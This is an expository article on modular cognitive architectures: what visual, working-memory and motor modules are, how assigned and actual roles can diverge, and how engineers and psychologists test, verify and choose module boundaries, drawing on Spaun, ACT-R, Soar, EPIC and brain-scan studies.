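# Modular cognitive architectures with visual, working-memory and motor modules, and how to know what each module does

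## What a modular cognitive architecture is

A modular cognitive architecture is a design for an artificial agent in which separate parts do separate jobs. Typically one part handles vision, another holds information for a few seconds, another produces movement, and a further process decides which of them acts next. The design stays the same from task to task, while the information inside it changes. Psychologists have used such designs as theories of the human mind. Engineers are interested in them because, if each part has a known job, they can examine, repair or replace that part without first understanding the whole agent.

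*A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012) describes Spaun, an agent made of 2.5 million simulated neurons. Its only input is a series of 28-by-28-pixel images, and its only output is the movement of a simulated arm. A small task shows what its parts are for. A picture of a handwritten 2 appears and then vanishes. A moment later a question mark appears, and Spaun writes a 2. It can also do this with lists of digits.

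The *visual module* turns images into a more compact description. Each picture is 784 numbers, but for this task the rest of the agent needs little more than the fact that they show a two. *Working memory* holds and updates the information a task needs, over seconds or a few steps. Here it keeps the two after the picture has gone. The *motor module* turns a chosen action, such as drawing a two, into low-level commands, which in Spaun are the torques at the arm's joints. *Action selection* determines what happens next and which module sends information to which. While digits are coming in, it routes the output of the visual module to working memory. When the question mark appears, it routes the contents of working memory to the motor module instead. Being good at recognising digits or moving an arm would not provide this control, and Eliasmith describes Spaun's task as, in a sense, one of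 coordination.

A *module* is a part of an agent with its own inputs, outputs and internal state, which an engineer can examine or replace separately. The idea is an old one in software. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) treated a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", meaning that it is defined primarily by the job it is given and only secondarily by its lines of code.

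Two modules exchange information through an *interface*, which consists of the channel between them and the form and meaning of what passes through it. Parnas wanted interfaces to reveal as little as possible about the inner workings on either side, and he illustrated this with a small program that makes an alphabetical index of lines of text. In one version, every module reads the same table of characters in the computer's memory, so changing how the table packs its characters means changing every module. In the other version, a single module stores the lines, and the others get characters from it by position, such as the third character of the second word of line five. The programmer can then repack the characters by changing only that module. Similarly, a new visual module could replace the digit agent's old one, even if it worked differently inside, as long as it delivered the same description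 in the same form.

A *cognitive architecture* is a fixed design of memories, processes and connections meant to support many different tasks. Spaun qualifies because the same parts perform eight tasks, from copying handwriting to answering questions about a list, without modification between tasks. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, takes "fixed" to mean that learning can add facts and skills to an agent's memories but cannot add modules or connections between them. In ACT-R and Soar, two long-lived architectures, working memory holds the agent's goals and its current picture of its situation, and most information exchanged between modules passes through it.

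Engineers can write a module by hand or train a neural network to be one. A neural network's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. A large network has billions of them, and looking at them one by one reveals almost nothing about what the network does. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) contrasts older architectures, which ran on rules that a person can read, with large language models, which consist of "billions of uninterpretable parameters".

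*End-to-end training* means adjusting all the parts of a system together to improve only its final output. For the digit agent, this would mean comparing the finished drawing with the correct one and changing the parameters of the visual, memory and motor parts to reduce the error. No step checks that the visual module has recognised a digit or that working memory has stored one. Engineers usually use this method to train a *single network*, a system trained as one whole with no parts assigned to named functions. They can also train a system with named modules end to end, but the training doesn't ensure that each module performs the function it is named for.

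### Layers, experts and mental modules

Several other things are called modules or resemble them. A *layer* of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. An engineer can remove it, but usually nobody has given it a particular job. Its interface is also only partly specified, because the form of the list is fixed but its meaning depends on how the neighbouring layers learned to use it during training. A layer from another network will therefore not normally work in its place. A visual module may well contain a dozen layers, with the module's job assigned to all of them together.

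The "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model are harder to tell apart from modules, partly because of the name. Many large language models use this design to save computation. Instead of one large block, a layer contains many smaller networks, the experts, and a small *router* that scores them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Only the few experts with the highest scores run. The layer's output is the sum of g_i(x) · E_i(x) over the chosen experts, where x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i(x) is the weight the router gives it. In the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, each such layer has 128 experts, and 8 of them run for each token. No one assigns an expert a subject, such as Java. The router and the experts learn together, and any division of labour is a by-product of that training.

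Researchers disagree about what that division is. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reported no obvious pattern by topic. The router spread scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts over the experts in much the same way, although it always sent indentation in computer code to the same ones. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as handling patent and legal citations.

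Two studies from late 2026 look in even finer detail and seem at first to contradict each other. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 text features that best predicted when a given expert would be chosen, and sorted them by meaning. If each expert had one subject, all 20 would fall into a single group. In the model gpt-oss-20b, they fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for a random set. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much more specialized experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, including one for Java and Android and one for the visible side of web pages. In the layer they examined most closely, 62.1% of features had exactly one expert as a main contributor.

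The two studies used different models and measured different things. Lasy and colleagues asked what gets an expert chosen, whereas Zhuo and colleagues asked what it adds to the output once it runs. An expert could be chosen on a mix of unrelated cues and still contribute something fairly narrow. This section doesn't need to settle the dispute, because on either account people found the roles by studying the finished model. An expert may have a describable role, but no designer assigned it or guaranteed that the expert would keep that role.

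The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word "module" for a kind of mental system. His book of 1983 lists nine marks of one, among them speed, automatic operation and characteristic patterns of breakdown. The most important is what he called informational encapsulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes as "more or less essential". An encapsulated system cannot draw on the rest of the mind's information. It has its inputs and its own private store, and that is all. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They go on looking unequal after the viewer has measured them, as if the result of the measurement could not get into the visual system. (Whether human vision really is sealed off to this degree remains in dispute.)

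A module in an artificial agent need not be encapsulated. A visual module is still a visual module if action selection may steer it towards one part of the scene. Fodor himself thought that the systems responsible for belief and planning were not modular, since anything a person knows might bear on what to believe next. By that standard, a working memory that gathers information from everywhere else would hardly qualify. Later writers loosened the term. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) based it on functional specialisation, which is much closer to what engineers mean. Fodor's criterion is still useful in practice. He argued that science makes progress with subsystems that behave roughly the same in isolation as they do in place. An engineer learns less from testing a module alone the more that module depends on the rest of the agent.

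### Assigned role and actual role

A module's *assigned role* is what the designer says the module is for. Its *actual role* is what the module does in the running system, as shown by tests. *Spaun*, a poster by Bekolay, Stewart and colleagues about the digit-writing agent, labels its boxes "working memory" and "motor processing". These labels are assigned roles, and experiments are needed to find out whether the modules perform them.

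A module's actual function can differ from its assigned role. Suppose an agent has to catch a moving ball. Its designer gives it a visual module to locate the ball in the current image, and a working-memory module to store earlier positions so that the agent can tell where the ball is heading. She trains the whole system end to end and rewards only catches. If the visual module has internal state that carries over from one image to the next, it may learn to store the last frame, compare it with the new one, and output both the ball's position and its direction. The agent catches the ball, but the visual module is now also a memory, and the working-memory module may be doing nothing. This is usually called *leakage*, meaning that information or computation turns up in a module whose assigned role does not include it.

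The agent's score doesn't reveal the change, but anyone who relies on the module labels can be misled. An engineer who switches off working memory and sees the agent keep catching the ball may conclude that the task needs no memory. If she installs a visual module that locates the ball more precisely but keeps nothing between frames, the agent will start to miss, and she will look for the fault in the wrong place. A visual network with nowhere to store the old frame could not have taken over the memory role, so the designer has some control over which roles can shift during training, though not over all of them.

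A part's name can also suggest an ability that the part lacks. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who give parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He wrote that such a researcher is "merely begging the question" until he shows that the part understands something (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). McDermott advised calling the part "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it understands anything.

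McDermott was writing about hand-written programs, where a sceptic could read the code. Trained modules are harder to check. Parnas had noticed that two programs divided into modules quite differently might be identical once assembled into runnable form. The division existed in the versions that people use to change and understand the program. With a trained network there may be no such version. The designer has a diagram with labelled boxes and a long list of parameters, and only testing can show whether each module performs the function on its label.

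Testing a module may not reveal everything it does, as the study of the brain shows. Researchers once thought the fusiform face area was dedicated to perceiving faces, but later work found it active in the perception of cars and birds too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar history for Broca's area, once considered the speech-production area and now also implicated in recognising other people's actions. The old labels described what each region did in the tasks tested, and claims about a module's actual role are open to the same kind of revision.

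### From production rules to language agents

The practice of building agents from memories and processes with known functions goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who from the late 1950s tried to capture human problem solving in programs. They came to favour the production rule, which pairs a condition with an action. One of their examples, which Sumers and colleagues repeat, is a thermostat rule that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. An agent with thousands of such rules needs a working memory to hold the facts that the conditions refer to, and an action selection process to choose between rules when several apply at once.

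*Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) traces Soar directly to this programme. Soar's developers mainly wanted to build general artificial agents, while ACT-R's mainly wanted to model human behaviour. EPIC gave perception, thought and movement separate processors with explicit timings. Researchers still work with Soar and ACT-R, but such systems became less popular in artificial intelligence as a whole over the decades. Sumers and colleagues say this happened because the systems suited only domains that logical statements can describe and needed a great many rules written in advance. Spaun also has separate modules, built from simulated neurons.

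The most recent cognitive architectures have a language model at the centre. Sumers and colleagues proposed organising language-model agents like the older architectures, with working and long-term memories and an explicit decision procedure, and *From Language to Action* (2026) investigates whether such an agent can serve as the core of a robot's cognitive architecture. Current systems have kept the older architectures' vocabulary more than their mechanisms. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compared ten historical architectures with current systems and found that a component labelled "memory" might be a saved checkpoint, a log of events, a searchable store, the text currently in the model's context, or a library of skills. According to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), language agents took over the distinction between stored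 facts and stored procedures from Soar and ACT-R without the machinery that enforced it, so a lesson about how to do something can silently overwrite a fact.

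## Why engineers want to know what each part does

Engineers who build agents from named modules want more than easy repairs. They also want grounds for trusting an agent in situations that nobody has tested. Their argument rarely appears in one place, but it comes down to four premises:

1. To trust an agent beyond the cases they have tested, people need some grasp of how it works.
2. Nobody can give a full account of how a large set of trained parameters works.
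3. An engineer can check a module on its own if it has a stated role and a narrow interface.
4. Checks on the modules add up to assurance about the whole agent.

If all four premises hold, engineers can justify a kind of trust in an agent built from modules that they can't justify in a single network. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons not to rely on a single network, and they are fairly easy to defend. The case for modules depends on premises 3 and 4, which both need more qualification than they usually get.

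### Trust beyond the tested cases

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) argues that passing the driving test human learners take is not enough to let an AI system drive. An examiner who passes a human learner assumes much that the test never measured, such as an understanding of the traffic rules and an awareness of what other drivers intend. For an AI system, the same result shows only that its outputs matched those of a competent driver under the test conditions.

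Running more tests is of limited help with a trained network. Programmers can measure how much of a conventional program their tests have exercised, for example by counting the branches that ran, but Sifakis points out that no comparable measure exists for the behaviour of a trained network. Success on hard cases, which testers tend to concentrate on, also doesn't guarantee success on easier ones. In simulated driving experiments that Sifakis cites, an agent could get through a complex junction and then fail in a simpler situation.

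Sifakis puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical systems at around 10⁻⁸ per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident from testing alone that λ is below 10⁻⁸, engineers would need about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or roughly 34,000 years. A fleet of a thousand cars could accumulate those hours in 34 years, but only if the software stayed the same throughout.

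People do trust some things they don't understand, such as general anaesthetics, which doctors used for generations without knowing how they worked. Doctors trusted them because of experience with many earlier patients who were similar to the next one. This doesn't contradict premise 1, which is about cases unlike the tested ones. The premise also requires only some understanding of the mechanism. For example, an engineer who knows that a car measures distance with cameras can predict trouble in fog before anyone has driven it in fog.

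Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, make the case by comparing AI with bad software. They retell an anonymous account of work on Oracle's database, whose millions of lines of code no one fully understands. To change one line, a programmer has to run millions of tests, which takes days, and then deal with the thousands that fail. Leahy and Alfour think AI developers are worse off, because Oracle's programmers can at least test a small piece of code in isolation. They add that in most engineering, progress eventually stops if people don't understand what they are building, whereas a neural network can become more capable just by training on more data.

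Premise 2 is the least disputed of the four. Researchers can explain pieces of some trained networks, but nobody has a complete explanation of a large one. Mathematical proofs about neural networks exist, but they are far from proving that a car is safe. Sifakis notes that they cover restricted properties, such as whether small changes to one input leave the output unchanged.

### What a person should be able to read

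People who want systems built from parts with known functions disagree about what engineers should be able to inspect. Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automatic verification, thinks it should be the agent's knowledge. If a self-driving car runs a red light, it may have lacked the rule, or it may have had the rule but given priority to something else. A camera at the junction would record the same event in both cases, but the two faults need different repairs.

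His proposed agent therefore keeps its goals, rules and picture of the world in an explicit knowledge base. Three modules use it: one for perception, one for responding to the world, and one for looking after the agent's own condition. An engineer could then look for cases that satisfy

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a)),

which means that agent x performed action a while its knowledge base recorded that a was not permitted. Sifakis is careful about what this achieves. The recorded knowledge may be wrong, and the agent may not obey the rules it has stored. If the modules are trained, leakage adds a further difficulty, because a decision may then depend on information that never passed through the knowledge base.

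Other people in AI safety have focused on the messages between parts. From 2023 some of them promoted "safety-first cognitive architectures", in which separate components propose plans, choose between them, carry them out and evaluate the results. Each component can be a language model, an ordinary program or a person. The components communicate in text that people can read and edit, and designers may give a model no lasting memory of its own. This gives a supervisor places to intervene, but less insight than it may appear to, because a plan written in plain English doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

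Conjecture, an AI safety company founded by Connor Leahy, wanted an AI system's reasoning to be familiar to people. Its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* describes a system that follows the same reasoning processes as people and makes those processes explicit. The company announced the idea in 2023. By December 2024, Leahy and Alfour had placed it last in a five-phase roadmap. The earlier phases were a software platform called Tactics, a new programming language, methods for combining many small programs, and a way to teach a model chosen facts while tracking what it generalised from them. They described the language as an early proof of concept and the research on teaching models as highly speculative.

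Conjecture's undated product page, *Tactics*, advertises for partners and presents the platform as the foundation of Cognitive Emulation. According to Wikipedia, Connor Leahy ran the company until 2026 and is now US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI. No complete Cognitive Emulation system seems to have been released publicly, so there is no evidence yet on whether one would be as understandable as its designers hoped.

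Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that engineers can inspect and verify each component of a cognitive architecture independently, because these architectures consist of distinct modules with clear interfaces. They also admit that most existing architectures cover only narrow tasks and took experts many years to build by hand. To address this, they propose training three large models on human behaviour. The first would predict what people do in a task. The second would write a short program describing how a person represents that task, and the third would carry out the inferences the program calls for. An engineer could read the program but could not read the model that wrote it in the same way, because that model would be a large set of trained parameters.

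### When parts can be understood separately

Herbert Simon had already described systems whose parts meet Fodor's condition, behaving much the same on their own as they do within the system, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions inside its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. Each part then behaves almost as if the others were absent over a short period, and over a long period the others affect it only through some aggregate of their state.

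Simon's illustration was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The temperature T_i of each cubicle changes according to

dT_i/dt = Σ_j k_ij (T_j − T_i),

where k_ij is the rate at which heat passes between cubicles i and j. Take two rooms with two cubicles each. Let k be 0.1 per minute between cubicles in the same room, and 0.0005 per minute between cubicles in different rooms. A temperature difference within a room then halves in about three and a half minutes, while the difference between the rooms' averages takes nearly six hours to halve. Someone predicting the next few minutes in one room can ignore the other room. Someone predicting the next day needs to know only the other room's average.

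An agent resembles this building if its visual module performs many calculations on each picture and then outputs a single label, but not if its modules exchange long lists of numbers at every step and keep adjusting to one another. A diagram with separate boxes looks the same in both cases, so an engineer has to measure how strongly the modules interact.

The comparison is limited because a short message can have a large effect, while a small flow of heat in Simon's building has only a small one. If the label changes from 2 to 7, the agent draws an entirely different figure, and a single bit may decide whether a car brakes. Weak interaction in Simon's sense requires small effects as well as few messages. A narrow interface makes a part easier to study, but a mistake can still have large consequences.

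### A known role with unknown contents

Premise 3 also faces a difficulty inside the module. In a 2022 interview on the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 151 Steve Byrnes*), the physicist and AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes observed that learning algorithms tend to produce large, inscrutable models full of unlabelled parameters. An engineer who uses such a model as a "memory" module knows what it is for, but still doesn't know what it has stored or in what form.

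The reply is that a known role at least narrows what she has to examine. It tells her what would count as a failure, which is hard to say about an arbitrary layer in the middle of a single network. The interface narrows the search further. Suppose that the digit agent's working memory receives only labels from 0 to 9 and holds lists of up to seven of them. There are 10 + 10² + … + 10⁷ = 11,111,110 such lists. A computer can try every one, however many unlabelled parameters the memory contains. (This assumes that the module starts afresh with each list and always treats the same list in the same way.)

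A narrow interface can also rule out classes of behaviour. If the motor module receives only a digit label, it cannot draw differently depending on who is in front of the camera. An engineer can establish this from the connections between modules, without understanding their parameters.

The visual module's role is just as clear, but it can't be tested on every possible input. Each input is a picture of 784 pixels, and with 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible pictures. The module's narrow output makes the modules after it easier to check, but not the visual module itself.

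Premise 3 is weakest for the module people most want to check. In an agent built around a language model, that model's role may be to "decide what to do next". Almost any information could be relevant to that decision, and almost any sequence of actions could result, so the role excludes very little. A designer can still limit which actions the model may request. But if most of the agent's intelligence is in one module, understanding that module is nearly as hard as understanding an agent built as a single network.

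### From checked parts to a checked whole

Suppose that engineers have managed to check every module. Three modules work in a chain, and each is right 99% of the time in its own tests. Since 0.99³ is about 0.970, it is tempting to conclude that the agent will be right 97% of the time. Written out in full, the probability that all three are right is

P(V) × P(W given V) × P(M given V and W),

where V, W and M stand for the visual, working-memory and motor modules each doing their job correctly. Putting 0.99 in all three places assumes that the modules' errors are independent and that each module receives inputs like those in its tests.

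In a simple chain, it matters little whether the modules' errors are independent. If each of three modules errs 1% of the time in use, all three are right 99% of the time if their errors always coincide and 97% of the time if they never do. Independence matters far more when one module serves as a backup for another. Two cameras that each fail 1% of the time will both fail only 0.01% of the time if their failures are independent. If fog causes all the failures, both cameras fail together 1% of the time, so the second is no help as a backup.

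A change in the inputs can lower the chain's success rate further. Suppose the engineers tested working memory with strong, clear signals. In the assembled agent, 10% of the visual module's correct outputs are faint because the handwriting was hard to read, and working memory retains only half of those. Working memory's success rate falls from 99% to 94.1%, and the chain's falls from 97% to 92.2%. The agent now makes more than twice as many errors as the engineers expected, although every module's test result was accurate. Even at the original 97%, an agent would complete a hundred independent actions without a mistake only about 5% of the time.

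Computer scientists have a method for dealing with this, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Instead of giving a module a general score, an engineer proves that it behaves correctly on stated assumptions about its inputs. The usual notation is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩, meaning that if the inputs of module M satisfy assumption A, its behaviour satisfies guarantee G. The engineer then makes sure that each guarantee supplies the assumption that the next module needs:

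⟨A⟩ V ⟨B⟩, ⟨B⟩ W ⟨C⟩ and ⟨C⟩ M ⟨D⟩ together give ⟨A⟩ V, W, M in sequence ⟨D⟩.

For the digit agent, A might be that the picture contains one upright, centred digit. B would be that the visual module sends the right label at full strength, C that the same label is available when the question mark appears, and D that the arm draws that digit. Engineers would now discover the problem of faint signals during design, because the proof for working memory depends on full-strength signals. They would have to show that the visual module always sends them, or else redesign the memory.

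Guarantees about each module may not be enough when modules depend on each other. Suppose the visual module uses hints from working memory, and each module is guaranteed to produce correct output as long as the other's output is correct. Both could be wrong all the time without either guarantee being false. The usual solution is to require that both modules start out correct and that each module's output at one step depends only on what the other did at earlier steps. Then neither can be the first to go wrong. This can show that something bad will never happen, but it does not by itself show that something good will eventually happen, since the two modules might wait for each other forever.

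Trained modules create a bigger problem, because a proof requires an exact statement of what the module should do. Sifakis distinguishes systems whose correctness can be defined numerically, such as a controller that turns a measured distance into a speed, from systems whose inputs or outputs need human interpretation. No one has a complete mathematical definition of a picture of a handwritten two, so engineers will probably have to settle for measuring the visual module's error rate on pictures that satisfy A.

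If each of the three guarantees fails at most 1% of the time when its assumption holds, the whole chain fails at most 3% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. Engineers can also turn some assumptions into checks that run while the agent is working. A few lines of code can detect a faint signal and trigger a second look at the picture, but they can't detect a confident label that is wrong. All of this covers only the connections the engineers have listed, so the proof doesn't apply to any other route by which the visual module passes information.

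Engineers still need to do this work when the parts are readable. Leahy and Alfour discuss Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the game Minecraft by writing short programs, called skills, and reusing them in later ones. A person can read every skill. Early skills such as "craftChest" were sensible, but some later ones, such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2", were too specific to combine well. Leahy and Alfour support building agents out of such pieces, but they consider keeping the whole collection coherent an unsolved problem.

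### What happens when one module fails

Some advocates of modules claim that good parts make a good whole, and also expect an agent to withstand the failure of a bad part. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, proposes separate modules for sound, vision and language, and says that "a failure in one module does not destabilize the whole". Her reason is that engineers can train each module independently.

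Independent training protects a module's own skills. If the digit agent's visual module breaks, the motor module can still draw a two as well as before, but the agent will not know when to draw one, because no other module receives the picture. More generally, in assume-guarantee reasoning, once an earlier module breaks its guarantee, the proofs for later modules no longer establish what those modules will do.

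Luthra's design also connects the modules closely while they run. They share a space of representations, and the language module sends its expectations back to the modules that process sound and images. In one of her examples, an expectation about which language someone is speaking affects how the audio module interprets the sound. This may well help in a noisy room, but if the expectation is wrong, the audio module may misinterpret the speech in a way that appears to confirm the expectation.

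A simple linear model illustrates how much feedback between modules could amplify an error. Suppose that an error in the language module produces an error g times as large in the audio module, which adds h times its error back to the language module. After many rounds, the original error has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − gh), as long as gh is less than 1. This factor is 1.33 if g and h are both 0.5, and 5.3 if both are 0.9. If gh is 1 or more, the error keeps growing. Whether a failure spreads therefore depends on the strength of the connections, which training the modules independently does not determine.

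Luthra's experiment doesn't test the claim, because she studied the activity inside a single existing network, Mistral-7B, while it processed 200 short texts from four subject areas. She used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that describe such activity as a short list of active features. She compared one autoencoder with 1,024 features, which covered all the texts, to a set of four with 256 features each, one for each subject area. For two texts from the same area, the overlap between their active features averaged 55.7% with the single autoencoder and 71.1% with the separate ones.

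That result measures how consistently the features describe similar texts. She did not disable any module to see what happened to the rest. Some of the gain may also come from the smaller number of features in each autoencoder. She trained a single autoencoder with only 256 features as a control, but did not measure the overlap for it.

Luthra also expects other modules to compensate when a sensor fails, as they might in a robot that can both see and hear a person approaching. To do this, the remaining modules need information that overlaps with what was lost, and they must be able to detect that the failed module's output is no longer reliable. In her speech example, the audio module would need to override the language module's prediction when the sound contradicts it.

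## Choosing the modules and their boundaries

The designer of an agent that sees, remembers and moves could give it one module for each ability, but could also split vision in two, merge memory with action selection, or build a separate module for every task. To guide this choice, designers have used measurements of human performance, the anatomy of the brain, and the job the agent has to do.

### Parts inferred from human performance

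In *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction* (1983), Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell described a computer user as a few simple processors with known speeds. Their Model Human Processor has a perceptual processor with a cycle of about 100 ms, and a cognitive and a motor processor with cycles of about 70 ms each. Pressing a key when a symbol appears takes one cycle of each:

100 + 70 + 70 = 240 ms.

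If the person must first compare the symbol with an earlier one, the model adds a cognitive cycle, for a total of 310 ms. People vary, so Card, Moran and Newell also gave a range for each cycle, and with those ranges the simple reaction could take from 105 to 470 ms.

They also used the model to explain the marks someone makes when moving a pen back and forth between two lines as fast as possible. The pen reversed about every 74 ms, which is close to one motor cycle. Corrections to keep the strokes between the lines came only about every 250 ms, which is close to the combined time of all three processors. This is some evidence for a boundary between the motor processor and the other two, because the person apparently made several strokes without waiting for visual feedback.

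In the 1990s David Kieras and David Meyer developed this kind of model into EPIC, a program that simulates a person doing a task. EPIC has separate processors for seeing, hearing, and controlling the eyes, hands and voice. A central processor applies if-then rules in cycles of about 50 ms, and any number of rules can fire in the same cycle. In EPIC, people doing two tasks at once therefore slow down only because both tasks need the same eyes or hands, or because they choose to put one task first.

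ACT-R, which John Anderson and his colleagues developed, has modules that run in parallel, but it applies only one rule at a time. The modules include vision, hand movement, long-term memory for facts, the current goal, and an "imaginal" module for intermediate results. Rules have access only to the modules' *buffers*. Each buffer holds one *chunk*, a small record with labelled slots, such as "type: digit, value: 2". According to Laird, ACT-R compares the conditions of its rules with the chunks in the buffers and selects one rule, based partly on how useful each rule has been. The rule can change a chunk, clear a buffer or send a module a request. Selecting and applying it takes about 50 ms.

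A simple ACT-R model of the first half of the digit task has four steps. One rule directs attention to the picture (50 ms), and the visual module encodes the digit (85 ms by default). Another rule requests a copy in the imaginal buffer (50 ms), and the imaginal module makes the copy (200 ms). The digit should be in memory 385 ms after the picture appears, and an experimenter can compare this time with people's performance.

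The memory module yields more surprising predictions. ACT-R gives each stored fact an *activation*, which rises with use and falls with time. Leaving out noise and the influence of context, the activation B of a fact used t₁, t₂, … seconds ago, and the time T needed to retrieve it, are

B = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …) and T = F·e^(−B),

where F is a constant that modellers fit to the data. For a fact used only once, these reduce to T = F√t. Waiting four times as long should therefore double the retrieval time, whatever the value of F. If people's retrieval times grew in proportion to the delay instead, the formula would be wrong.

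When a prediction fails, it is harder to say which part is at fault. In 2001 Eric Schumacher and colleagues had people press a key to show where a circle had appeared while naming the pitch of a tone. After five practice sessions, some of them did both tasks together almost as fast as either alone. This seemed to favour EPIC over ACT-R, which applies only one rule at a time and so should have produced delays. Anderson, Niels Taatgen and Michael Byrne replied in 2005 with an ACT-R model in which practice merges several rules into one. Each task then needs the rule system only briefly, and because tones take longer to recognise than circles, the two tasks seldom need it at the same time. Both architectures could account for nearly the same response times, so the times did not determine which one had the right parts.

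Engineers who base their modules on human performance get a set of parts that psychologists have tested on many tasks, but they also get human limits that most engineers don't want. Laird notes that in real applications, ACT-R's small buffers lead designers to add extra buffers for particular tasks, whereas Soar puts no limit on the size of working memory. An engineer can keep ACT-R's division into modules and drop its limits, but the timing data then support the design less, because the limits helped produce the predictions that matched those data.

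### Testing the Common Model on brain scans

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom summarised what ACT-R, Soar and similar architectures share. Their *Common Model of Cognition* has five parts: perception, action, working memory, long-term memory for facts, and procedural memory, which holds the rules for what to do next. Perception connects to action both through working memory and directly.

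The Common Model describes a mind and makes no claim about brain anatomy. In 2021, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues, in *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, tested whether it describes the brain too. They used functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, from 200 people doing seven tasks. They matched each part to a brain region, with working memory in the prefrontal cortex and procedural memory in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Then they fitted the equation

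dy/dt = Ay + Cx,

where y lists the activity of the five regions, x records the events in the task, C says how strongly those events drive each region, and A says how strongly each region drives the others. A connection that a theory leaves out has a zero in A.

The comparison included six other patterns of connections. In three, one region was a hub that exchanged signals with all the others, which had no links to one another. The hub was the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe, which stood for long-term memory. The other three were hierarchies running from perception to action, with the basal ganglia at different points. A Bayesian comparison, which rewards a good fit and penalises unnecessary flexibility, strongly favoured the Common Model in every task and across all tasks combined.

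Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, found that the Common Model also did best for 168 people who were lying in the scanner with no task. They point out that the method can only compare the patterns researchers give it and cannot discover a pattern from the data. These studies compared seven of about a million (2²⁰) possible patterns, since five regions can have 20 one-way connections between them.

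All seven patterns had the same five parts, which is a bigger limitation for anyone choosing modules. The result favours one way of connecting those parts over six others, but it doesn't show that five is the right number or that the boundaries between the parts are in the right places.

A later study also raises doubts about how much the scans reveal about some of the parts. In *Less Than the Sum of its Parts* (2025), Steffen and Sibert repeated the comparison for 100 people doing one of the tasks, and the Common Model again did best. They then tested whether the fitted model predicted each region's activity better than a flat line at that region's average. It did so for perception in 94 people, working memory in 54 and action in 45, but for procedural memory in only 9 and long-term memory in only 5. It beat the flat line in all five regions for only 2 people.

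The rival patterns did about as well on this test. On average, a region passed in 41.4 people under the Common Model and in 39.4 to 42.4 under the others. The Common Model therefore can't have outperformed the others by predicting more of the regions. The poor fits may be partly due to the scanner's limits, since the basal ganglia are small, deep and hard to image. If so, the poor fits wouldn't be evidence against the procedural-memory module, but the scans would also provide little evidence about its connections.

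### Parts copied from anatomy

A designer can also start with the brain's wiring and work out what each part might do. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese organisation, has promoted this approach since 2015. *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) argues that there are too many ways to combine learning methods to search them all. The brain is an existing general intelligence, so following its layout should narrow the search.

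Few programmers know neuroscience, so the Initiative divides the work. Neuroscience specialists write a *brain reference architecture*, and programmers build software from it. The document has two linked diagrams. One shows groups of neurons and the bundles of fibres between them. Each group contains one cell type in one region, and the Initiative assumes that all neurons in a group carry the same kind of information. The other diagram shows software components, with a proposed function for each component and a meaning for each signal.

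In Yamakawa's example, one group of neurons in the basal ganglia corresponds to a component that estimates the value of each action, and a group of dopamine neurons corresponds to one that calculates how far the outcome differed from what the agent expected.

The method for getting from the first diagram to the second is *Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition*. In the current version, which the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) sets out, a designer does the following:

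1. Collect the known anatomy around a brain region and draw it as a graph of circuits and connections.
2. Settle on the exact region and its overall function together, making sure that the function fits the signals entering and leaving the region.
3. Break the function into components so that each component matches a circuit and each message matches a real connection. List as many such diagrams as possible.
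4. Reject the diagrams that contradict findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

The anatomy helps the designer more when more connections are missing. Suppose a function has three steps, each of which sends its result to the next, and the region has three circuits, A, B and C. There are six ways to assign the steps to the circuits. If the only connections run from A to B and from B to C, just one of the six works. If every circuit connects to every other in both directions, all six work, so the wiring doesn't help the designer choose among them.

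The guide recommends choosing a fairly large region for a similar reason, because a small, simple one leaves too many possible functions. It also tells designers to keep every diagram that remains after the last step. If only one remains, they may not have listed enough diagrams.

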